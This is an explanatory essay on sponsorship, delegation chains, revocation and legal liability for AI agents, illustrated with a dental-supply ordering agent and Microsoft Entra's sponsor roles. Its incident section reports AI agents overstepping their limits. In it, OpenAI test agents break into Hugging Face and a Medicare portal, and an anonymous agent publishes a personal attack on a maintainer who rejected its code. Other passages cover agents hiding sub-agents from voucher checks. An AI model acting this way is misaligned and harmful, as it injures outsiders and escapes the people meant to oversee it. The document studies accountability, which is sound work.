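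Links lower down may also be weaker than those near the top. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how information is lost at each handover. One agent summarises the user's task and passes on only part of it, and the next may use a credential that identifies the software but not the user. If reliability fell from 0.99 at the first link to 0.95 at the fifth in equal steps, all five links would hold about 86% of the time. But a parent that reviews its sub-agents' orders may catch a fault further down before it does any harm.

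### Proof at the third and fourth hop

A hop is one handover of authority, such as from the dentist to the ordering agent or from that agent to the glove buyer. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung reviewed about 80 sources in *AI Identity* (April 2026) and concluded that no deployed protocol could prove cryptographically which person had authorised a particular action at the third or fourth hop. OAuth handles a single hop well, but no widely deployed token carries a record of a longer chain that others can verify, and services have no common vocabulary for checking that permissions narrowed at each hop.

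Few organisations could reconstruct the chain by watching their agents instead. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility of communication between agents.

Several prototypes now address the problem. *AIP* (March 2026) adds a signed block to the token at each hop, and nobody can remove earlier blocks. It rejected all 600 attacks in its tests and added 2.35 milliseconds to a multi-agent task that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It lists testing in real work between organisations as a next step.

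Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, examine what happens when someone steals a sub-agent's key. In some designs, only the company running the sub-agent signs the record that names its parent. A thief with that company's key could then present an agent as the dental practice's sub-agent, although the practice had never heard of it. Liu and Yu require the parent's company to sign as well, so the stolen key alone is not enough to forge the record.

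Checking chains five levels deep took about half a millisecond per hop on a laptop. In a cloud test, one machine signed for the parent and another for the child. All 1,000 valid records passed, and the system rejected an unregistered parent and a cancelled key. In a separate test with a working language model, a task took an average of about 813 milliseconds with both companies' signatures and the checks, and about 771 milliseconds with no signatures.

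The parent has to be online whenever a sub-agent at another company joins the chain. A thief with both companies' keys can still forge the link, and a company can rewrite the part of the chain in its own systems. Liu and Yu controlled every machine in their tests, so they didn't show that independent companies could make the scheme work together.

Hardware doesn't yet solve this problem either. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for agents, found no complete method for combining remote attestations across a chain of agents on different machines.

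The proof that Otsuka and colleagues found missing therefore exists in the laboratory but is still missing from everyday use. In September, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* still described the agreement on how to close that gap as an intuition shared by a few early sources.

A sponsor rule can work with a less complete record. The wholesaler doesn't need to know which person approved the glove order if it can trace the glove buyer's voucher to the insurer's promise and that promise covers orders signed with any key in the chain. After a mistake, the insurer needs the fuller record to find out which agent made it and decide whether to keep covering that agent.

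### Sub-agents without vouchers

An agent might also start a sub-agent without telling anyone. It could rent a computer, install an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and give it a job. A wholesaler that checks vouchers would turn this sub-agent away. But the sub-agent could pass its order to its parent, which has a voucher and could sign the order as its own. The wholesaler would see nothing unusual, and the insurer would have to pay if the order was a mistake. This is reasonable, since the insurer agreed to cover whatever the parent signs, but it means an insurer can have to pay for mistakes made by agents it doesn't know exist.

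Blycha and colleagues propose that the parent agent's control software block requests from any unregistered sub-agent. Spending limits would restrict how much computing power the parent could rent for it, and the software would reduce the parent's permissions if it detected a sudden burst of new connections. The contract could also make the responsible person liable for sub-agents created in secret, which would give that person a reason to look for them. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that none of this prevents someone from running an open-weight model on outside hardware. Businesses can refuse to deal with such an agent, but that won't stop one that gets what it needs by breaking into computers.

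People with honest purposes also run agents without vouchers. Otsuka and colleagues describe employees whose useful agents lack company credentials. When the company's systems block those agents, the employees move them to channels that nobody monitors. In the Gravitee survey, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents but monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average. This is another reason to let parents approve low-risk sub-agents on the spot, since a busy practice has little reason to skip the voucher for a glove buyer if getting one takes a second.

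### Copies, forks and mergers

Suppose the purchasing cooperative runs a second copy of the ordering agent during a busy week and gives it the same private key. Together the copies can overspend the voucher's limit, just as one agent can by showing its voucher to several wholesalers. Otsuka and colleagues warn that hundreds of copies could share one credential. Tying the key to a particular machine makes unauthorised copying harder but doesn't rule it out.

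The simplest solution is to treat a copy as a sub-agent, with its own key and a share of the original's budget. Blycha and colleagues do this by registering each copy as a child of the agent that made it. The insurer can then see that there are two agents, even if they are identical, and how much each may spend.

A fork is a copy that goes on to change. The two agents start out the same, but after a month one may have new instructions, different memories or a payment card. The insurer examined only the original. It could cover the fork as a sub-agent at first and require a new examination once the fork's model, instructions or tools change. The records Liu and Yu use can label an agent as a branch of another, a further-trained version or a combination of several, but Liu and Yu haven't fully worked out or tested the rules for each label.

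A merger is harder to fit into a chain. In AESP's hierarchy every agent has one parent, so an agent formed from two others has no obvious place. Suppose the glove buyer, with $15,000 from one insurer, merges with another practice's agent, which may spend $2,000 on anaesthetics under a different insurer's voucher. If the merged agent adds up their permissions, it might spend $17,000 on anaesthetics, which neither insurer agreed to cover. If it keeps only the permissions they had in common, it can't buy anything.

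Both vouchers should therefore end at the merger, and the new agent should apply for its own. Ibrahim and Li include a form of delegation that takes effect only when several parties approve it. The two insurers could use this to issue a joint voucher with separate limits for gloves and anaesthetics. One insurer could also take on the whole risk after examining the merged agent. If neither insurer will sign, the new agent has no sponsor, no matter how good the records of the two original agents were.

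## Keeping, transferring and withdrawing sponsorship

An agent that hasn't changed can also lose its sponsor, because the sponsor resigns, goes bankrupt or no longer wants the risk. Microsoft Entra, which controls who can log in to an organisation's systems, already has procedures for some of these cases. Its Entra Agent ID product, generally available by May 2026, gives AI agents their own identities, and each identity must have a sponsor from creation.

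### Sponsors, owners and managers

Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent among three roles. The sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. The owner, typically a developer or IT specialist, looks after the agent's settings and credentials. The manager is the person the agent reports to in the organisation chart.

Suppose the purchasing cooperative runs the dental practice's ordering agent under Entra. The purchasing officer who wanted the agent would be its sponsor, and the engineer who maintains it would be its owner. Their powers differ as follows:

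| | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required at creation | Yes | No | No |
| Who can hold the role | People and some groups | People and software accounts | People |
| Change settings and credentials | No | Yes | No |
| Choose the agent's sponsors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable it | No | Yes | No |
| Delete it reversibly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restore it or delete it for good | No | Yes | No |

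Until September 2026, Microsoft's documentation contradicted itself on who could re-enable a disabled agent. One passage listed this among the sponsor's powers, and another reserved it for owners. Microsoft corrected the contradiction on 4 September, as shown in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* on Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to the documentation. A sponsor who disables or deletes an agent by mistake now has to ask an owner or administrator to recover it. Microsoft added the same point to its user guide, according to Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026).

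Letting sponsors stop agents but not restart them makes sense. A sponsor such as a purchasing officer can act on a suspicion without understanding the software, and someone who does understand it has to be involved before the agent runs again. But owners are optional, and an agent without one has to wait for an administrator to restart it, so a mistaken stop on Friday evening might last until Monday.

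If a person creates an agent through an application and doesn't name a sponsor, she normally becomes its sponsor. Microsoft exempts people with agent administrator roles from this default, so that they don't become responsible for every agent they set up. A program that creates agents without a user present has to name a sponsor. Making the creator the sponsor by default resembles Brin's appeal to the duties of creators, but someone who clicks through a set-up page may not realise that she has agreed to answer for the agent.

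A group can also be a sponsor, and every member then has a sponsor's powers. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, at most five of them groups. With 95 individuals and five groups of 200, as many as 1,095 people could disable the agent, and each might assume that someone else was reviewing it. A group works better as a backup to one named person, since some member will probably be at work when the agent has to be stopped.

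Microsoft accepts only certain kinds of group as sponsors. Its *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that the system has to find out quickly who is responsible for an agent and which agents a person is responsible for. One accepted kind updates its own membership when someone's details in the directory change. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* warns that a new member added this way may wait up to 24 hours for a sponsor's powers, so a purchasing officer who joined the group in the morning might be unable to stop the agent that afternoon.

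### A sponsor inside one organisation

In Brin's scheme, the sponsor ranks above the agent and has a soul kernel. In Entra, a sponsor is a person or group in an organisation's directory, usually an employee, although outside guests also qualify. Entra also has no capability threshold, so an agent that sorts e-mail needs a sponsor just as much as one that manages the payroll.

Microsoft recommends that each agent identity have a designated party accountable for its actions, but Microsoft's documentation doesn't itself make that party legally liable. The purchasing officer has to review the agent's permissions and decide whether to keep it, but she hasn't promised to pay for four thousand boxes of gloves. The wholesaler has no reason to know her name, because it is in the cooperative's directory and not on the agent's voucher.

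An Entra sponsor therefore cannot replace the insurer, but the insurer could make its voucher conditional on the cooperative always having a named employee in this role.

### When the sponsor leaves

If the purchasing officer resigns, her sponsorships pass automatically to her manager, according to Microsoft, but the transfer doesn't alert anyone. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without further set-up, the agent keeps running with its old permissions and "no human actively knows they are now responsible".

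To prevent this, an administrator can set up a workflow, a series of tasks that the system carries out when an employee leaves or changes jobs. Microsoft provides three tasks for managing sponsorship. One e-mails the employee's manager, another e-mails the agent's other sponsors, and the third transfers the sponsorship. The new sponsor can then check whether the agent still needs all its permissions.

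Even so, the agent can be orphaned, meaning it keeps running after its sponsor has gone. Microsoft specifies that the transfer task works only if the directory lists a manager for the person leaving, so it could fail for the head of the cooperative. Semperis, which sells software for finding orphaned agents, adds that deleting a sponsor's account can leave an agent with no sponsor. If the IT department disables the account instead, the agent still appears to have a sponsor, and Entra doesn't count it as unmanaged.

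*Troubleshooting — Control 2.26*, an independent guide for financial firms, lists similar failures. In one, agents still show their old sponsor three weeks after she left. In another, the system has the sponsor's leaving date but never starts the transfer. The guide also covers an outage in the connection to personnel records, which could stop the system from receiving notice of any departures. It lists these as symptoms for administrators to look out for, so we can't infer from them how often the failures happen.

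A simple safeguard is to check each agent's sponsors against the list of active accounts every night and report any agent without an active sponsor. Wholesalers could similarly check insurers against the regulator's list of licensed companies.

Expiry dates provide another safeguard. Entra can give an agent permissions in an "access package" that ends on a set date. Entra notifies the sponsor beforehand, and she can ask for an extension, which may need fresh approval. If she does nothing, the agent loses the permissions, so an orphaned agent will eventually lose them even if nobody has noticed that it is orphaned. But a useful agent may also stop working because the notice went to someone who no longer reads her e-mail.

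Microsoft is also previewing a policy for idle agents. Once an administrator turns it on, the policy notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. This would remove forgotten agents but not an orphaned agent that still places orders every day. Other policies in preview would help more with that problem because they can require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors.

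### The review load

Passing a departing sponsor's agents to their manager can give that manager more agents than she can review. Suppose she sponsors 40 agents, and three of her staff who sponsor 40 each leave. She now has 160 agents. At 15 minutes per agent each month, her reviews go from 10 hours a month to 40. Entra's limit of 100 doesn't prevent this, because it caps how many sponsors an agent can have, not how many agents a person can sponsor.

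Microsoft expects organisations to have thousands or even millions of agents, and concludes that manual oversight won't be possible. Reviewing 10,000 agents for 15 minutes each per month would take 2,500 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 16 people.

Software can do part of the job by flagging agents that spend more than usual or have permissions they never use. Sorting agents by risk would also save time. If ten of the manager's 160 agents could do serious damage, she might give each of those 15 minutes a month and each of the other 150 five minutes a quarter. Her load would fall from 40 hours a month to 6 hours and 40 minutes. But someone has to sort the agents correctly, and a manager who has just inherited 120 of them may not know what they do.

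A sponsor rule could limit each person's review load so that sponsors don't approve agents without looking at them. When a sponsor's departure pushes a manager over the limit, the organisation would have to find other sponsors for some of the agents or switch them off.

The same calculation applies to an insurer. If its reviewer costs $60 an hour, reviewing an agent for 15 minutes a month costs $180 a year. A dental practice might not pay that to save a few hours of ordering, so the insurer would have to review low-risk agents less often or rely on the cooperative's checks.

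### Expiry and revocation

The voucher for the practice's agent is valid until 28 February. If the insurer withdraws it on 10 December, a wholesaler that checks only the signature and the dates will accept it for another 80 days.

One solution is for the insurer to issue each agent a new voucher every morning, valid for one day. To withdraw sponsorship, the insurer stops issuing new vouchers, and the wholesaler never has to look anything up. The last voucher remains usable for up to 24 hours. But if the insurer's system is down for a day, every agent it covers has to stop. Daily renewal would also have to be automatic, so it wouldn't show that anyone had examined the agent recently. The insurer would still need a separate schedule for reviews.

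The other solution is revocation, the withdrawal of a voucher before it expires. The insurer still issues three-month vouchers but publishes a list of the voucher numbers it has withdrawn. If it updates the list every hour and the wholesaler downloads it every six hours, a withdrawal can take up to seven hours to reach the wholesaler. An agent that spends $800 an hour could spend another $5,600 in that time, compared with $19,200 in the 24 hours a daily voucher might last.

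These figures leave out the time it takes to notice a problem. If the insurer reviews the agent once a month, the agent might misbehave for weeks before the seven hours begin. A faster alarm, such as a message to the insurer whenever an order is ten times the usual size, would therefore help more than a faster list.

A revocation list also works only if shops refuse vouchers they can't check. For certificate logins, Microsoft by default lets a sign-in succeed when the certificate's issuer has no revocation list, although administrators can make it fail. This default keeps people working, but a shop that followed it would let an agent use a withdrawn voucher. Refusing every unchecked voucher would turn away honest customers whenever the list was unavailable. The wholesaler could accept an unchecked voucher for a $320 order but refuse one for a $32,000 order.

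Disabling an agent in Entra may also take time to have full effect. Microsoft says that disabling an agent stops it from getting new access tokens. A token the agent already has might still work until it expires, unless the service receiving it checks whether the agent is still active.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), an agent's wallet carries out an action only if the person who delegated it owns the agent, the delegation's dates include the present, and a status list shows that she hasn't withdrawn it. The list is on a blockchain, which takes time to make each entry final, so a payment could go through while a withdrawal was still pending. Important actions therefore have to wait until any earlier withdrawal has taken effect.

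To close this gap, Ramil and colleagues make any action above a set value wait longer than the blockchain should ever need to make an entry final. If that takes at most 15 seconds, the wait might be 30. Any withdrawal the owner submitted before the wait began would then be on the list when the wallet checked it. This assumes that fewer than a third of the computers running the blockchain are faulty. A 30-second delay wouldn't matter for a glove order, but it would be too short for the owner to spot a mistaken order and withdraw sponsorship.

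Withdrawal should affect only later orders. If an insurer could back out of an order the wholesaler had already accepted, it could do so after any expensive mistake, and its vouchers would be worthless. The insurer should also cover orders placed before the wholesaler could reasonably have learned of the withdrawal. With the list above, it might remain responsible for seven hours. After that, a wholesaler that hadn't downloaded the latest list would bear the loss.

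### Withdrawing a parent's voucher

If the ordering agent signed its sub-agents' vouchers, the insurer can stop them all by cancelling the ordering agent's voucher, provided wholesalers check the whole chain. If the insurer signed each sub-agent's voucher separately, those vouchers stay valid until the insurer cancels them too, so it needs a record of which sub-agents belong to which parent.

In Entra, organisations create agents from templates called blueprints. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains that disabling a blueprint blocks its existing agents and prevents anyone from creating new ones from it. Some blueprints are shared between organisations, and Entra Diff reports a recently added warning in the documentation that disabling a blueprint globally can make agents elsewhere fail.

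How much the insurer should withdraw depends on why it is withdrawing. If hidden instructions on a web page have taken over the ordering agent, any voucher it signed may be part of the attack, so all its sub-agents should stop. If only the glove buyer has gone wrong, the insurer can withdraw the glove buyer's voucher, which also stops the nitrile buyer and the urgent buyer below it but lets the mask and paper buyers continue. The $14,000 left in the glove buyer's budget goes back to the ordering agent.

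Sometimes a parent is replaced even though it has done nothing wrong. For example, the cooperative might switch to a newer version of the ordering agent while the mask buyer is still waiting for a delivery. The insurer could then move the mask buyer to the new parent after checking the mask buyer's instructions and remaining budget. The insurer should have to approve this move deliberately. If sub-agents kept running by default, the insurer might overlook one, which could go on spending money with no parent to supervise it.

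Cascading withdrawal does the most damage near the top of a chain. If the insurer lost its licence, every agent it covered would lose its sponsor on the same day. In Brin's scheme, the same would happen to the agents of an entity that lost its soul kernel. Browser makers face a similar problem when they stop trusting a company that certifies websites.

### Stopping at once or allowing time

One reason to stop an agent immediately when it loses its sponsor is that agents act quickly. An agent under an attacker's control could spend the rest of its $40,000 limit in minutes, so even an hour's notice would be too long. While an agent has no sponsor, the wholesaler also has nobody to cover the cost of its mistakes. And if agents could keep working for months without a sponsor, their deployers would have little reason to look for one.

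But an abrupt stop can also do harm. Suppose the ordering agent is moving the practice to a cheaper glove supplier. It cancels the standing order with the old supplier, but before it can place the new one, the insurer leaves the market and withdraws all its vouchers. The new supplier refuses the agent's order, and if the cooperative's system shuts down agents without vouchers, the agent can't warn the dentist. She finds out when the last box is empty and has to cancel her afternoon appointments, although the agent made no mistake.

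Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that existing agents may fail if an administrator disables their identities. For policies that block many agents at once, it recommends starting in "report-only" mode, which shows what a policy would block without blocking anything. The guide for financial firms gives its highest severity rating to agents stopping overnight after a sponsor leaves, causing production work to break down. It gives a lower rating to agents that still list a sponsor who left three weeks ago. That ranking suits the firm, whose customers notice an outage immediately, but a supplier with an unpaid bill might consider the outdated sponsor listing more serious.

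Abrupt stops may also lead people to avoid the sponsor system. In a warning reproduced by Entra Diff (2026), Microsoft says that disabling agent identities across an organisation can push teams towards ordinary application accounts, which are less transparent and have "no enforced sponsorship". A stop meant to remove agents without sponsors could therefore increase their number.

If a sponsor suspects something is wrong with its agent, the agent should stop at once. If the sponsor simply wants to leave, the rule could require it to give 30 days' notice and remain responsible until the notice ends. During that time, the agent could finish its current work and place routine orders up to, say, $2,000, but not start sub-agents or deal with new suppliers.

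A sponsor that has died or gone bankrupt can't remain responsible for another 30 days. The voucher could therefore name a successor that has agreed in advance to take over, much as Entra transfers an agent to its departing sponsor's manager. For the dental practice, the cooperative might agree to cover up to $2,000 of orders for 30 days while it looks for another insurer.

If there is no successor, the agent should be limited to actions that never required a sponsor, such as buying gloves with payment in advance, and to telling the dentist about unfinished orders. If it still has no sponsor after 30 days, the cooperative should disable it but keep its records, because a new sponsor will want to examine them and the wholesaler may still have claims from before the stop.

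## Tracing harm and deciding who pays

The wholesaler knows which agent ordered four thousand boxes of gloves because the agent signed the order and showed a voucher. The victim of a break-in has no such record, so it has to notice the intrusion, learn that an AI agent was responsible and find out whose agent it was before it can ask anyone to pay. Agents harmed outsiders in at least three well-documented incidents in 2026, and each was hard to trace for a different reason.

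### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test, and OpenAI attributes the attack to their attempts to solve it. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI, which is also a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether the incident had affected its data.

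An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, but nothing initially linked it to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When they warned Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably involved, told Hugging Face, and announced this on 21 July.

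The identification took nine days from the start of the attack and required the two companies to compare evidence. Working out what each agent had done took longer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. If one company answers for all 700, Hugging Face doesn't need to know which of them did the most damage.

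A sponsor rule would probably not have prevented the attack. The agents were in a closed test and were not supposed to deal with outsiders, so they would have had no vouchers, and an agent can break in without the other party agreeing to deal with it. OpenAI was already the agents' developer, creator, deployer and principal, so the rule would not have added another party to pay. But if the rule had led OpenAI to promise in advance to pay for whatever its agents did, Hugging Face would not have had to prove that OpenAI was careless.

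### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the e-mail the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

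The Australian government therefore got its first notice 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the problem, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling the agency. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and he accepted that it should have reported sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the e-mail. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants investigators to find out why the government's own systems missed the breach.

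The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. But searching for similar incidents is expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records and had notified more than 100 organisations. The review of agents' tests goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A small sponsor could not afford such a search, so it would need records that are easy to search from the start.

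Requiring vouchers at the portal might not have helped, because the agent got in through a public page that needed no account or password. But if sponsors had been required to notify victims within 72 hours, the time European data-protection law gives companies to report a personal data breach to the regulator, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, since a sponsor can't report what it hasn't noticed. To shorten those, the rule would also have to require sponsors to check their agents' records regularly.

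AI companies can currently choose whether to tell their victims, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to make reporting compulsory in legislation due in 2027, and that both companies would welcome the requirement.

### An agent with no known operator

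In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human to be involved in each contribution. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and of guarding his own position. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and later posts on his blog.

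Shambaugh could see the agent's account but not who ran it. The agent used OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on a home computer, so no AI company could turn it off. It kept running for six days after it published the post. Shambaugh publicly asked whoever was responsible to contact him. Someone eventually did, anonymously, and described the agent as a social experiment. This person denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. They had also switched between models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything the agent did.

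A sponsor rule would have made the most difference here if the sites hosting the agent's code and blog had enforced it. Shambaugh could have asked the sponsor to take down the post and stop the agent, and sued the sponsor if the post was defamatory. The operator could still have moved the blog to a host that didn't check for sponsors.

People also have good reasons to publish anonymously, and some will use an agent to help them. A registry that reveals a name only under a court order would protect them better than having someone publicly vouch for the agent, but Shambaugh would have needed a lawyer to find out whom to complain to. A sponsor that forwards complaints and can stop the agent would solve most of his problem without revealing the operator's name.

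### Four rules for the sponsor

Finding the sponsor helps the victim only if the sponsor owes them something. Suppose the dental practice's ordering agent damages the wholesaler's stock database, which costs $100,000 to repair. The freelance programmer who built the agent made the mistake that caused the damage, and has $15,000. The insurer sponsoring the agent took reasonable care. The table shows who bears the loss under four possible rules, assuming the programmer is legally at fault and pays as much as possible of what the insurer doesn't cover.

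| Rule for the sponsor | Sponsor pays | Programmer pays | Wholesaler loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only if careless | $0 | $15,000 | $85,000 |
| Liable for whatever the agent does | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Liable up to a fixed sum, here $40,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Liable only if the creator can't pay | $85,000 | $15,000 | $0 |

#### Only if careless

If sponsors are liable only for carelessness, an honest sponsor can control its risk by examining its agents and supervising them properly. More parties would then be willing to sponsor, and at lower prices. But courts would have to decide what proper supervision of an agent involves, which few have done.

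The Hugging Face attack shows how hard that decision could be. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same kind of test the agents were taking in July, and the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected server offline, tightened its controls and told a supplier about a flaw in its software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got onto the internet again the next day.

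Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the earlier signals as missed warnings. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of them could have led to an earlier response. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable company, knowing what OpenAI knew on 7 July, would have resumed the tests. OpenAI could cite the repairs it had just made, and Hugging Face could cite the alarm that OpenAI's staff had dismissed ten days earlier.

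Most of this history comes from OpenAI's own records. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review didn't cover the warnings in May and June. Someone harmed by a less forthcoming sponsor's agent might never learn that there had been warnings. If liability depends on carelessness, the rule should require the sponsor to keep records and prove that it was careful, rather than leaving the victim to prove that it wasn't.

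Another weakness is that a careful sponsor pays nothing for the damage its agents cause, however many it vouches for, so it has no financial reason to sponsor fewer. If each agent has a one in a thousand chance of causing serious damage despite every reasonable precaution, a sponsor with 10,000 agents can expect ten such accidents.

#### Whatever the agent does

Under full liability, the wholesaler has to show only that the agent caused the damage and that the insurer sponsored it, so the two sides don't have to argue about whether the insurer took enough care. The insurer takes every expected accident into account when it decides how many agents to cover and what to charge. It also has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of requiring.

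The price of sponsorship would rise, and some useful agents would not find a sponsor. The wholesaler might also become careless, because if it knows the insurer will pay for everything, it has less reason to check whether a small dental practice really wants four thousand boxes. Courts often reduce damages when a victim's carelessness contributed to the harm, and a sponsor rule could do the same.

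Someone also has to decide what counts as the agent's conduct. If a thief takes over the purchasing cooperative's server and misuses the ordering agent, the insurer is probably better placed than the wholesaler to bear the loss, because it can require the cooperative to improve its security. It would be harder to justify making the insurer pay if the thief copied the agent's software and ran it elsewhere under a different name.

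#### Up to a fixed sum

The sample voucher caps the insurer's liability at $40,000. A cap lets the insurer set a price and keep enough money in reserve. It also helps the wholesaler, which can read the limit before shipping and refuse orders that would exceed it.

Shambaugh, Hugging Face and Services Australia had no chance to reject a low cap, because they never agreed to deal with the agents that harmed them. If the insurer and the cooperative could set the cap for harm to strangers between themselves, both would save money by setting it at one dollar. So the law would have to set a minimum, as it does for car insurance in many countries.

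#### Only if the creator can't pay

Making the sponsor a backup for the creator fits Brin's view that creators should take responsibility for their creations. The programmer, who made the mistake, pays first. The insurer has a reason to prefer agents whose creators have money, because it will pay out less often.

The drawback is delay, because the wholesaler might have to sue the programmer, win, and spend months trying to collect before the insurer owed it anything. In the matplotlib case, the victim would have had nobody to sue. The rule would need to treat a creator as unable to pay if the victim couldn't find or collect from them within a short time, such as 60 days. It could also have the insurer pay at once and then seek repayment from the programmer, which would give the same final result as the last row of the table without the wait.

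For ordinary customers, the best of these is probably to make the sponsor pay without proof of carelessness, up to the sum stated on the voucher. For strangers, the sponsor should also pay without proof of carelessness, but up to a higher minimum set by law. If the sponsor was careless, neither cap should apply.

### When an agent appoints another agent

American law already has a rule for people who delegate work. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, summarises the law on acting for someone else. It isn't binding, but courts often follow it. Under section 3.15, a subagent is a person an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for a principal. The agent may appoint a subagent only if the principal has given permission or has led others to believe that the agent has it. The agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent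 does.

Suppose the dentist hires a human broker to buy supplies and lets the broker use an assistant. The assistant orders four thousand boxes of gloves. If the order was within the authority that the dentist gave the broker, or appeared to give, it binds the dentist as if the broker had placed it. The wholesaler collects payment from the dentist, who can seek compensation from the broker if the assistant broke her instructions. The wholesaler doesn't need to know how the broker and the assistant divided the work.

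Noam Kolt, a law professor, applies this rule to AI in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). An AI agent that divides a task among other agents raises the same questions as the broker about whether it had permission to delegate and who answers for the result. Kolt uses agency law to identify such problems, without claiming that AI systems are agents in the legal sense. He also doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as pay, monitoring and the threat of a lawsuit, will work as well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't easily interpret.

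Software isn't a legal agent because the Restatement defines both agents and principals as persons, meaning human beings or organisations that can hold rights and owe duties. Its commentary treats computer programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, its user faces legal consequences like those for any other faulty tool, even if nobody expected the malfunction.

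The law treats both the ordering agent and the glove buyer it started as tools, so Section 3.15 can't make the agent responsible for the buyer. Responsibility for both programs falls on people and companies, but it is less clear which ones. The dentist benefits from the orders and the cooperative runs the software, so a court might call either of them the software's user.

The rule does apply if the parties are companies. If the cooperative is the dentist's legal agent and hires another firm whose AI system buys the gloves, that firm is a subagent, and the cooperative is responsible to the dentist for the firm's conduct. A sponsor rule could produce a similar result by contract when there is no second firm. The insurer's voucher would cover the sub-agents' orders, and the cooperative would agree to repay the insurer for any that fell outside the dentist's instructions.

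### What the law already requires of developers and deployers

No law in Europe or California yet requires an AI agent to have a sponsor, but some provisions already cover how responsibility shifts between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them.

The EU AI Act puts most of its regulatory duties for "high-risk" systems on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider and takes over those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes one substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Ordering gloves is unlikely to be high-risk, but screening job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the cooperative adapted the ordering agent to screen applicants for dental practices, it would become the provider and take on the provider's duties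 once they applied.

The original provider would lose those duties for the adapted system but would still have to give the cooperative information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Article 25 doesn't determine who compensates a rejected applicant, but it is a useful model for a sponsor rule because it allows for cases where a deployer changes an agent so much that the original developer is no longer the right party to supervise it.

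The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers compensation for harm from defective products, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. A manufacturer is liable even if it took care, and so is a company that substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control. A court can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that the victim would find it too hard to prove one.

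The directive would not help the wholesaler, because only human beings can claim under it. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover property or data used only for professional purposes, or purely financial losses such as an unpaid bill. For the same reasons, it would not cover Hugging Face's losses. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, which may protect a hobbyist who publishes an agent's code. A patient injured by a faulty medical agent would have a much stronger claim.

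Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The laboratory, the programmer and the cooperative therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the ordering agent acted on its own. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, and each defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or shares the fault with someone else.

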